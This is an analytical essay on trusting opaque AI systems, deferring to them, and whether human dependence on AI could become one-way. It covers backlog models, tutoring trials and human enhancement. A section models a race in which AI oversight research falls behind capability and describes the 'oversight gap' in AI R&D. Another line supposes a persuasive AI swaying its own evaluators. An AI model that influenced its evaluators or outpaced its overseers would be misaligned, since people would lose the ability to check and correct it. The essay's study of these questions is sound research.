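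A defender of AI could answer that human reasoning is never fully transparent either. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, points out that some uncertainty is inevitable even in entirely human science. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, but another doctor can examine the same patient and ask what the first one noticed.

Not understanding a system matters most after it fails. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with aircraft. After a crash, investigators read the flight recorders, reassemble the wreckage and work back to the cause. If a language model contributed to an accident, they might identify the harmful output but not what inside the model produced it. People can use a record of one failure in 10,000 uses to estimate how often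 the model will fail, but not to work out how to prevent the next failure. Engineers could retrain the model and test it again, but they might not know whether they had fixed the cause or only the cases they tested.

### Does it matter whether AI is an expert?

*Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026) disputes the idea that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) replies that the comparison only has to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The reply also says a system could be both an expert and a scientific instrument.

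Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, no matter how accurate they are. They think a person and an AI system can together form an expert if the person uses the system in the right way, and that people should place their trust in that combination.

For a patient deciding whether to take a drug, what a doctor adds to an AI system's diagnosis matters more than whether the doctor is called an expert. A doctor who knows which patients the system tends to misjudge can catch some of its mistakes. If the doctor only reads out the diagnosis, other doctors have no reasoning to question.

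### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than scientists at the core tasks of science. They still think science should aim at human understanding, which has three dimensions:

- Comprehension is people's ability to explain claims, assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment is their ability to challenge claims and, when necessary, reject them.
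- Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

A finding is verified when people have confirmed it by an accepted method, such as replication or a computer-checked proof. It is understood when people can also explain, defend and contest it. Reliability may be enough for knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), for example, argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though it is strongly opaque. Heidari and Mohseni can accept this because they treat understanding as a separate aim.

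They expect people to understand a shrinking share of verified findings if AI produces results faster than people can absorb them. Suppose a field starts with 10,000 findings, all of them understood. Each year AI adds 5,000 verified findings, and people come to understand 500 of them. After ten years, people understand 15,000 of the field's 60,000 findings, or a quarter.

Whether that is enough depends on which quarter it is. Heidari and Mohseni want people to work first on findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that bear on what people should pursue. They also want papers to state whether any human can explain an AI-found result and whether an argument relies on results nobody understands. Otherwise, a series of papers that build on one another could look well understood when the first is not.

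Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, and one objection is that science has always lost understanding in this way. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing such tasks, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the tools' builders. Earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would expose its errors. Even in the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, people designed the strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases.

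The first part of this reply has exceptions, since specialists sometimes retire without teaching anyone. But people have a good chance of recovering what those specialists knew, because humans have understood it before. They have no such assurance about knowledge that has only ever existed in an AI system.

Some of Heidari and Mohseni's reasons have little to do with reliability. They think understanding is valuable in itself and that a society needs it to govern itself. A patient who only wants a cure might not give these reasons much weight. But Heidari and Mohseni also think people need understanding to notice and correct failures, and medicine offers a way to test that claim.

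### Anesthesia and lithium

Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. Their other example is lithium, which doctors still prescribe for bipolar disorder.

Doctors began using chloroform as an anesthetic in 1847. In 1848 a 15-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform during a minor operation on her toe. The physician John Snow studied such deaths, blamed overly concentrated vapor, and designed an inhaler to control the concentration. He could do this without knowing how chloroform acts on the brain, because its effects appeared within minutes and he could vary the dose.

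The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. One of his first patients later died of lithium poisoning. Doctors now measure the lithium in patients' blood and usually aim for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per liter, because poisoning can begin at about 1.5. In a Danish trial published in 1970, researchers switched 39 of 84 women on lithium to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, but none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had.

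So doctors could correct their use of both treatments without a full explanation, by seeing the results, changing the dose, or comparing treated and untreated patients. Lithium couldn't influence the researchers testing it. The substances also stayed the same, so a trial from 1970 is still evidence about a lithium tablet today.

Doctors do understand a lot about how the body handles lithium, however. They know that the kidneys remove it, so they can predict that dehydration may raise its level in the blood. A hospital that used 100 treatments without knowing how any of them worked would have to test 4,950 pairs to find out which were dangerous in combination. Medicine can cope with a few treatments like lithium, but it would be much harder to correct if every treatment were like that.

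A drug discovered by an AI system would be like lithium in that doctors could test it without the system's help. The comparison is weaker for a system that chooses treatments for individual patients, because an update might change how it chooses and a persuasive system might influence the doctors who evaluate it. The history of medicine is therefore better evidence for using AI's discoveries than for relying on its judgment.

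### Why a good record may not carry over

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) thinks scientists can have good reasons to rely on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. But he thinks a record of success is not enough, and that the justification must differ from those for relying on instruments or experts.

Developers usually test a network on new examples from the same source as its training data, but a network that passes may still fail elsewhere. Suppose two networks each diagnose 95% of one hospital's chest X-rays correctly. One has learned what infected lungs look like, while the other has learned to recognize images from the portable machine that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, only the first will still work. Engineers can't see this difference in the original test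 results, and they may miss it if they can't tell what each network relies on.

AlphaFold2 also has limits outside the cases it is known for. Its developers warn that they haven't validated it for predicting the effects of mutations. A single mutation can make a protein unfold, but AlphaFold2 may still predict a folded shape.

Duede also points out that unusual events are much more common in some fields than in others. The tallest of 10,000 people is only slightly taller than the tallest of 1,000. But if losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, the largest of 10,000 losses will typically be about ten times the largest of 1,000. A system that did well on 1,000 such cases would soon face a loss far larger than any in its test.

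People can trust an instrument in new cases if they know how it works. Someone who has checked a mercury thermometer in ice water and boiling water can rely on it at 50°C, because mercury expands steadily as it warms. Duede says scientists don't have this kind of knowledge about when a neural network's success will carry over to new cases.

When people rely on human experts, they can draw on what they know about human minds. Kim borrows an example from David Danks in which a ball rolls into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might treat the ball as only an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing. Passengers might not expect this, even after watching the car drive well for months. Developers can train a car to anticipate the child, but they first have to think of the problem or discover it in testing.

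Human experts also make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, and many AI systems now handle a wider range of problems than the specialized models Duede discussed. But people then use those systems for more questions that nobody has tested them on.

### Should a system's answer replace one's own reasons?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two ways to treat an answer from a system with a better record than the user's. Under preemptionism, the answer replaces the user's own reasons. Lange prefers the total evidence view, under which the user weighs the answer alongside those reasons.

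The case for replacing human experts is that a less reliable person will usually make results worse by overruling the system. Suppose that out of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, a system gets 950 right and a doctor gets 800 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 230 times, and the system will be right in 190 of those cases. If the doctor overruled the system in a random half of the disagreements, correct diagnoses would fall from 950 to 875.

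But doctors don't have to choose at random. Suppose the doctor overrules the system only 20 times, when it lacked relevant information such as a patient's recent trip abroad. If the doctor is right 15 of those times, the total rises from 950 to 960.

Lange's rule is that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
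2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

This is closer to replacement with exceptions than to weighing, because a user who finds no exception defers to the system. Still, looking for exceptions keeps people involved, and Lange thinks it would help experts preserve their skills.

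The exceptions become harder to use as the capability gap widens. If the system got 999 of 1,000 diagnoses right, it would be right in more than 99% of its disagreements with the same doctor. The doctor would need a very strong reason to overrule the system, and might not understand enough to know what it had overlooked. A second AI system would be less help than a second doctor if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

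### What would be enough?

In practice, the two sides agree on a lot. Ross would accept an opaque system that met her conditions and was suitably certified, preferably with independent systems to compare it with. Ortmann would accept reliability that trustworthy people had established by testing. Heidari and Mohseni would let patients take an AI-discovered drug that had passed clinical trials, as long as researchers kept looking for an explanation of it and the label said that nobody had one yet. When the stakes are exceptional, they would even let AI carry out research without human understanding, but only if the people affected, or their representatives, decided this democratically and openly. The results would get priority for later study.

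Ortmann disagrees with Heidari and Mohseni about whether people should keep trying to understand a system's results once they have good evidence that it is reliable. Ortmann thinks relying on the system doesn't require this, while Heidari and Mohseni think it does, and no record of reliability would fully change their minds. If people could verify that AI shared their aims, they would have less need for understanding as a safeguard, but Heidari and Mohseni would still value it for its own sake and for self-government.

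Both sides of this debate need people who can tell whether a system is reliable. Biologists could check AlphaFold2's accuracy because laboratories had measured the protein structures independently. People can't check the answers to some other questions, including many about tax policy. They would have to rely on the system's record on questions they can check, without understanding enough to know whether that record carries over.

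## When would dependence on AI become one-way?

People who rely on a system they don't understand are much better off if they could stop, and whether they could depends on more than how far the system's abilities exceed theirs. Calculators are far faster than people at arithmetic, but most adults could add up a restaurant bill without one, and schools could teach long division to anyone who has forgotten it.

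Some users would find it harder than others to stop relying on AI. Suppose a bank calculates interest on 10 million accounts every day. A clerk who took a minute per account would finish 480 in an eight-hour day, so without machines the bank would need about 21,000 clerks. If it calculated interest once a month instead, it would need only about 1,000. Customers would get worse service, but the bank could keep operating.

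### Three ways to end dependence

The bank could give up its machines even though its clerks are much slower. People may likewise be able to stop depending on an AI system without matching it, either by understanding what it has already given them or by accepting a lower standard of work.

To match the system, people would have to produce equally good new results about as quickly. Go professionals can't do this, but they could still play well if every Go program disappeared.

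Understanding the AI inventions already in use is easier than inventing new ones as fast as AI does. If an AI system had designed a hundred drugs and doctors and chemists understood them all, they could keep making them, adjust the doses and develop replacements without it, even if they discovered new drugs more slowly. With only the recipes, they could still make the drugs, but if bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic that nobody understood, chemists might not know which part of the molecule to change.

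Recipes also help more with discoveries than with services. A drug still works after people switch off the system that found it. But if a system that balances a power grid from second to second stops, a replacement has to take over immediately.

People could also go back to older drugs, or run the grid less efficiently with human operators, as long as the older methods and the people who know them are still around. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any scientific question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but they worry that nobody could carry on the work if the oracle were gone. So they want young researchers to practice the core skills of their field without AI until they are competent, and universities to test this with live analyses and oral exams. They cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming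 library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and had not saved much time.

Dependence on an AI system is one-way if people can't match the system, can't understand what they already use from it soon enough to manage on their own, and can't bear the losses from doing without it. If they can bear those losses, the dependence is temporary, even if they never match the system or understand anything it did.

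### A backlog of results

A simple model shows how growth rates affect whether people can come to understand the AI results they already use. The numbers are invented for illustration. People start with 100 results that they use but don't yet understand. Each year they come to understand, or "absorb", 60 results, while 50 new ones arrive. The backlog shrinks by 10 a year and clears in 10 years.

Now suppose that arrivals grow continuously at 10% a year while absorption stays at 60. The backlog after t years is:

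100 + 500(e^(0.1t) − 1) − 60t

At first, people absorb results faster than new ones arrive, so the backlog falls. After about 1.8 years, arrivals reach 60 a year and the backlog is about 91 results. From then on, the backlog grows without limit. The table compares this case with others and shows what would happen if the starting backlog were 1,000 results instead of 100.

| Case | Backlog of 100 | Backlog of 1,000 |
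|---|---|---|
| Arrivals stay at 50 a year and absorption at 60 | Clears in 10 years | Clears in 100 years |
| Arrivals grow at 10% a year | Falls to about 91, then grows without end | Falls to about 991, then grows without end |
| Arrivals and absorption both grow at 10% a year | Clears in about 7 years | Clears in about 24 years |
| People stop accepting new results | Clears in 20 months | Clears in about 17 years |

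The size of the backlog affects how long people need to clear it, and a hundred years may be too long to be useful. But whether it clears at all depends on how fast absorption and arrivals grow, and on whether people are willing to forgo new results. If absorption grew at 5% a year while arrivals grew at 10%, the backlog would fall to 80 after about three and a half years and then rise.

People can catch up in every case if they stop accepting new results, but the later they stop, the longer it takes. If arrivals grow at 10% a year and people stop after 10 years, they have about 360 results left to absorb, which takes six years. If they stop after 20 years, they have about 2,100 left, which takes 35 years, or most of a career. A dependence that was fairly easy to end can therefore become very hard to end, even though no single result has become harder to understand.

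Arrivals may grow faster than 10% a year, since some measures of AI capability have been doubling every few months. If arrivals doubled every year, the backlog would begin to rise after about three months. Absorption couldn't grow at 10% a year forever unless people found new ways to learn. After 50 years, they would have to absorb results about 150 times as fast as at the start, and the number of researchers is unlikely to grow that much.

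In the model, all results are equally difficult and people can eventually understand each of them. If in practice nobody could understand ten of them, people could never clear the backlog, though they might be able to stop using those ten. Results also tend to build on one another, so one that nobody understands may hold up work on many others. Researchers who spend their time explaining old results find fewer new ones, a tradeoff that Heidari and Mohseni accept.

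### A race between capability and oversight

People do the absorbing in the backlog model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider a race in which AI systems do all the research, including research on how to oversee AI. A stands for the capability of AI software. S stands for oversight capability, which includes monitoring AI systems, controlling them and getting them to pursue the aims people intend. The amount of research labor is proportional to A. A fixed share of it, θ, goes to oversight, and the rest goes to capability:

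dA/dt = c A^(1 − β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1 − β_S) × (θkA)^λ_S

Here λ measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The symbols λ_S and β_S measure the same things for research on oversight, and c, c_S and k are constants.

Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for capability as an illustration, taking both values from an earlier working paper. When A doubles, labor also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by about 2.6. But new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate roughly in half. Overall, the growth rate rises by about 31%. Because growth keeps speeding up, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a sign that the equations stop being realistic rather than a forecast.

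The outcome depends on the difference between λ and β. Call it ε for capability, where it is 0.39, and ε_S for oversight. As A approaches infinity:

- If λ_S is less than ε, oversight stops improving at some finite level.
- If λ_S is at least ε but ε_S is less than ε, oversight improves without limit, but the ratio S/A falls toward zero.
- If ε_S equals ε, the ratio settles at a value that depends on θ.
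- If ε_S is greater than ε, the ratio rises without limit.

Suppose extra labor helps both kinds of research equally, but ideas about oversight get harder to find slightly faster, so that β_S is 1.20. Then ε_S is only 0.20, and S/A falls toward zero whether AI systems spend 10% or 90% of their labor on oversight. As in the backlog model, a head start makes no difference in the long run.

It may make a big difference before then, and so may the share of AI labor spent on oversight. If AI systems spent half their labor on oversight instead of none, A would take about 2.6 times as long to become infinite, or about 44 months instead of 17 with the illustrative numbers. Li and colleagues prove that in a version with any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in further research, A never becomes infinite in a finite time. But it still grows extremely fast. With a three-month delay,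 the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every six months.

Slowing capability growth doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. In one of their examples, AI systems move more of their labor to oversight as A rises, just enough to turn the explosion into steady exponential growth. If A and S both start at 1, by the time A reaches 100, 90% of the labor goes to oversight but S is only about 13. When A reaches 10,000, the share is 99% and S is about 140. Oversight falls behind because ideas about it get harder to find so quickly.

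These results depend on strong assumptions. The equations leave out limits on computing power and data, and Li and colleagues point out that S/A may not be a good measure of adequate oversight. They recommend measuring how fast oversight research responds to extra labor and how quickly the research gets harder, as well as how much money it receives. They don't conclude that spending a fixed share on safety is useless.

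Even if oversight won this race, people might still depend on AI, because AI systems would do the overseeing. The equations also omit the option of stopping, which was the quickest way to clear the backlog.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure something similar in real companies. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research and development needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents at a company make 1,000 decisions a week that a person should review. The staff have time to review 800, but managers ask them to review only 500, so the gap is 500 decisions. Current staff could review 300 of those, but the company would need more reviewers or better tools to cover the other 200.

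Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and people can monitor the systems continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, human researchers have more time to check the results. But automation also produces more to check, and a company may respond by employing fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to find errors. Decisions may also matter more if each new model is a bigger leap than the last.

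According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. If a person needs an hour to review each day of agent work, review would take about three hours of an eight-hour day. At a ratio of 8, it would take the whole day. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because an agent may run for a day without doing much useful research.

Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many defects are found in its work. They would be seriously concerned if high-stakes use and defects rose together. People could use these figures to spot a growing oversight gap before anyone needed to stop using the system. But a small gap doesn't show that people could do the research themselves.

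### What makes stopping expensive

Giving up AI costs a company more if others keep using it. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year with AI. If both stopped using it, each would earn $80 million. If only one stopped, most of its customers would leave and it would earn $20 million, while its rival earned $160 million. Stopping therefore costs a company $20 million a year if both do it, but $80 million if it acts alone. A company that valued its independence at $30 million a year would stop only if its rival agreed to stop too. It would also want to check that its rival was keeping the agreement, because by cheating the rival could earn $160 million instead of $80 million.

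Countries could face the same problem with weapons or scientific research, and they might lose more than money. So dependence could be temporary for the world but one-way for each country. Competition also discourages people from preparing to stop using AI. A hospital can keep its doctors in practice by having them diagnose some patients without AI, but this costs money every year, and a hospital that doesn't do it can charge less.

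People may also be unwilling to give up the benefits of AI even when nobody is competing with them. If AI-designed drugs saved 100,000 lives a year, a government that withdrew them would have to justify the decision to patients who knew they might die as a result. The people who would benefit from greater independence might not have been born yet. Even Heidari and Mohseni, who value understanding highly, would not ask patients to make this sacrifice.

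Benefits also become harder to give up as people build on them. By common estimates, nearly half of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. When the first large-scale factory making ammonia for this fertilizer opened in 1913, the world had fewer than two billion people, and they managed without it. The world now has more than eight billion, and farmers couldn't feed them all with the methods of 1913.

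The world's dependence on fertilizer is one-way by this report's definition, since people can't give it up, even though chemists understand very well how it is made. It is less worrying than dependence on a superhuman AI because many companies can make fertilizer, engineers can repair the factories, and scientists can look for alternatives. People might be unable to replace an AI system that nobody understood, or to correct its faults, so understanding such a system is valuable even if they never plan to stop using it.

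Stopping also becomes harder as older skills disappear. If a country trained no neurosurgeons for thirty years because AI did the operations, it would need more than a decade to train new ones, and might have nobody left to teach them. It could reduce this difficulty by training a few each year. People could also test how hard stopping would be on a small scale, for example by running one hospital department without AI for a week. A trial this short would miss problems that appear slowly, but it would show which tasks the staff could no longer do.

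### Experts need their clients

Human experts depend on other people too. A surgeon needs patients to earn a living, and relies on farmers, electricians and lawyers. If all the surgeons in a country demanded an outrageous price, other people could refuse to pay, and the surgeons would soon miss their income. This gives patients some power as a group even if none of them understands surgery, though some surgeons may still be dishonest.

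For now, AI systems also depend on people to build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centers. The companies that own the systems need customers, and courts can hold those companies responsible. But an AI system has no medical license that could be revoked. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and that nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members.

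If AI and robots could do all the work that keeps AI running, AI systems would no longer need people's labor, and their owners might not need most people's labor either. People would then have little they could threaten to withhold, and would have to rely on the systems' aims, the owners' goodwill, or laws they could still enforce. Systems that reliably aimed to help people would treat them well anyway, but people would have to judge those aims correctly, which is hard if they can't follow the systems' reasoning.

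Mutual need can also make it harder to stop relying on AI. A government that received most of its tax revenue from AI companies would have a strong reason to keep them in business. So AI companies' need for customers protects people from mistreatment more than it helps them stop relying on AI.

### Could AI teach people faster?

People could also try to end their dependence by learning faster. In the backlog model, suppose better teaching immediately doubled absorption from 60 to 120 results a year, while arrivals grew at 10% a year. People would clear the backlog of 100 in about 18 months. But nearly nine years after the doubling, arrivals would pass 120 a year and a new backlog would start to build up. Without the doubling, arrivals would have overtaken absorption in less than two years. Each doubling of human learning speed delays that point by about seven years at this rate of growth,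 but would delay it by only one year if arrivals doubled every year.

Tutoring by AI is the most practical way to speed up learning today, and some of the first trials are promising. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested an AI math tutor in a trial of 165 students at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and edited it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a character or two changed. Students who used the AI tutor did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

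This suggests that one tutor could help more students by using AI, but not that students learned faster than they would with a good human tutor. The experts were also teaching school mathematics, so they could spot the AI's mistakes. Nobody could supervise an AI tutor this way if it were teaching something no human understood.

How students use AI also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had been able to use AI scored higher on the first test and had a smaller advantage on the second. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students who choose to use AI as a tutor may be keener to learn,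 which could explain part of this difference.

AI may therefore help people absorb knowledge or let them avoid having to absorb it. Students facing a deadline will often prefer to avoid it, even if society would benefit more if they learned.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) finds very few thorough evaluations of AI tutors, though it mentions a trial in which one improved students' performance and engagement in a Harvard physics course. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Medly, a tutor that helps British teenagers practice written answers for science exams. The comparison group revised on their own as usual. The trial was partly an attempt to find a quicker way to evaluate tutors, because developers keep changing them.

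These trials involve hours or weeks of learning, mostly of established knowledge. A tutor that helps someone pass a physics course twice as quickly may not halve the time it takes to become a physicist, which also depends on practice, experience and tacit knowledge. None of the trials measured how much faster a whole field could understand new results.

### Could parents have cleverer children?

Tutoring does not change the brain's basic abilities. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) consider a way to change the abilities people are born with. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) could test several embryos and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence.

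*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average compared with choosing at random. This figure comes from a simulation in which the embryos' expected IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 11.5 points. By the same calculation, choosing the best of 100 embryos would add about 19 points, so ten times as many embryos would less than double the gain.

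This assumes that parents can tell which embryo is best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimates that parents choosing from ten embryos could gain at most about 9 points from the kind of genetic prediction it considers. Its estimate is 3 points with the best predictor available in 2016, and between 0.4 and 0.7 points after also allowing for embryos that don't survive the process. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an upper limit of 6 points for ten embryos.

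Some providers already sell such tests. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns that the predictions are very uncertain and that children may suffer if they don't meet their parents' expectations. He wants policymakers to consider banning the practice, but might eventually allow cautious use to avoid serious diseases that appear late in life.

Small average gains could still matter a lot to a society. If everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise about ninefold, from roughly 1 in 740 to 1 in 78. Many more people would then be capable of difficult research. But nearly all parents would have to use IVF, with predictions far better than today's.

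It would also take a generation, since a child born in 2027 would be unlikely to finish training as a researcher before the early 2050s. In the backlog model with 10% growth, arrivals would be about 12 times as high after 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations.

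They also discuss iterated embryo selection, which avoids waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, use these to create new embryos, and repeat the process, perhaps every six months. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* explains that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, but that scientists would first need a reliable way to make human sperm and eggs from stem cells. The children would also be less closely related to their parents.

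Iterated selection could produce far more capable people, but even if ten rounds took only five years, the children would still have to grow up and go to school. It therefore couldn't help much if AI opened an unbridgeable gap within twenty years.

### Implants and merged minds

Brain-computer interfaces could in principle help adults straight away, but in 2026 they are mainly experimental devices for people with paralysis or other serious disabilities. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that an implant had turned a woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. That was a big improvement for her, since she could no longer speak clearly, but it is well below the 160 or so words a minute of ordinary conversation.

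A faster connection between brain and computer might not help healthy people much. They act on only about 10 bits a second even with working hands and voices, so an implant that reads their intentions may not extract much more. Faster input wouldn't speed up learning either, because the eyes already take in far more than anyone can understand. An implant would instead have to help the brain form new concepts or hold more of them at once. No existing device has done this for advanced knowledge, and nobody knows how to write a surgeon's skill into another person's brain.

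*No more experts*, a speculative blog post, describes a future in which expertise can be copied digitally. It assumes that people understand intelligence well enough to reproduce it on a computer, and it ignores any advantage in speed. People could then copy an expert's mind and combine the useful parts with their own. At first, the copies would only answer questions. Later, someone who doubted a politician's claim could merge with a copy of a policy expert and judge the claim for themselves. Anyone could absorb years of training in a small fraction of the time, so experts would lose their advantage. The post predicts that people who refuse to do this will have trouble competing.

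If this worked, it would largely end laypeople's dependence on human experts. Two people have the same kind of mind, so there is some reason to hope that one could use what the other knows. But a superhuman AI might store its knowledge in forms that don't fit into a human mind, even a digital one. People could enlarge their minds to make room, but the more they changed, the less it would be the original people who understood.

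Merging would also make checking harder. A layperson who merges with an expert may take on the expert's biases as well as their knowledge, and would then find the expert's conclusions convincing for the wrong reasons. The post suggests isolating the combined mind and inspecting its results carefully. But whoever inspects the results would need to be able to judge them, and merging was supposed to provide that ability.

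### A new class of experts

Enhanced people would be a new class of experts to everyone else, unless everyone became more capable at the same time. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if current IVF patients alone could choose from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

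An ordinary person would then depend on enhanced people as well as, or instead of, AI. This might be better, because enhanced people would have peers who could expose their mistakes and biases, and they might care about unenhanced parents and friends. They would also need other people's work, at least until AI could do it. But if rich families bought most of the enhancements, the new experts might share interests that differ from everyone else's.

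Unenhanced people might also be unable to replace enhanced experts by training some of their own, which is how a society replaces its surgeons. If no amount of study could teach them what enhanced people know, they could replace an enhanced expert only with another one.
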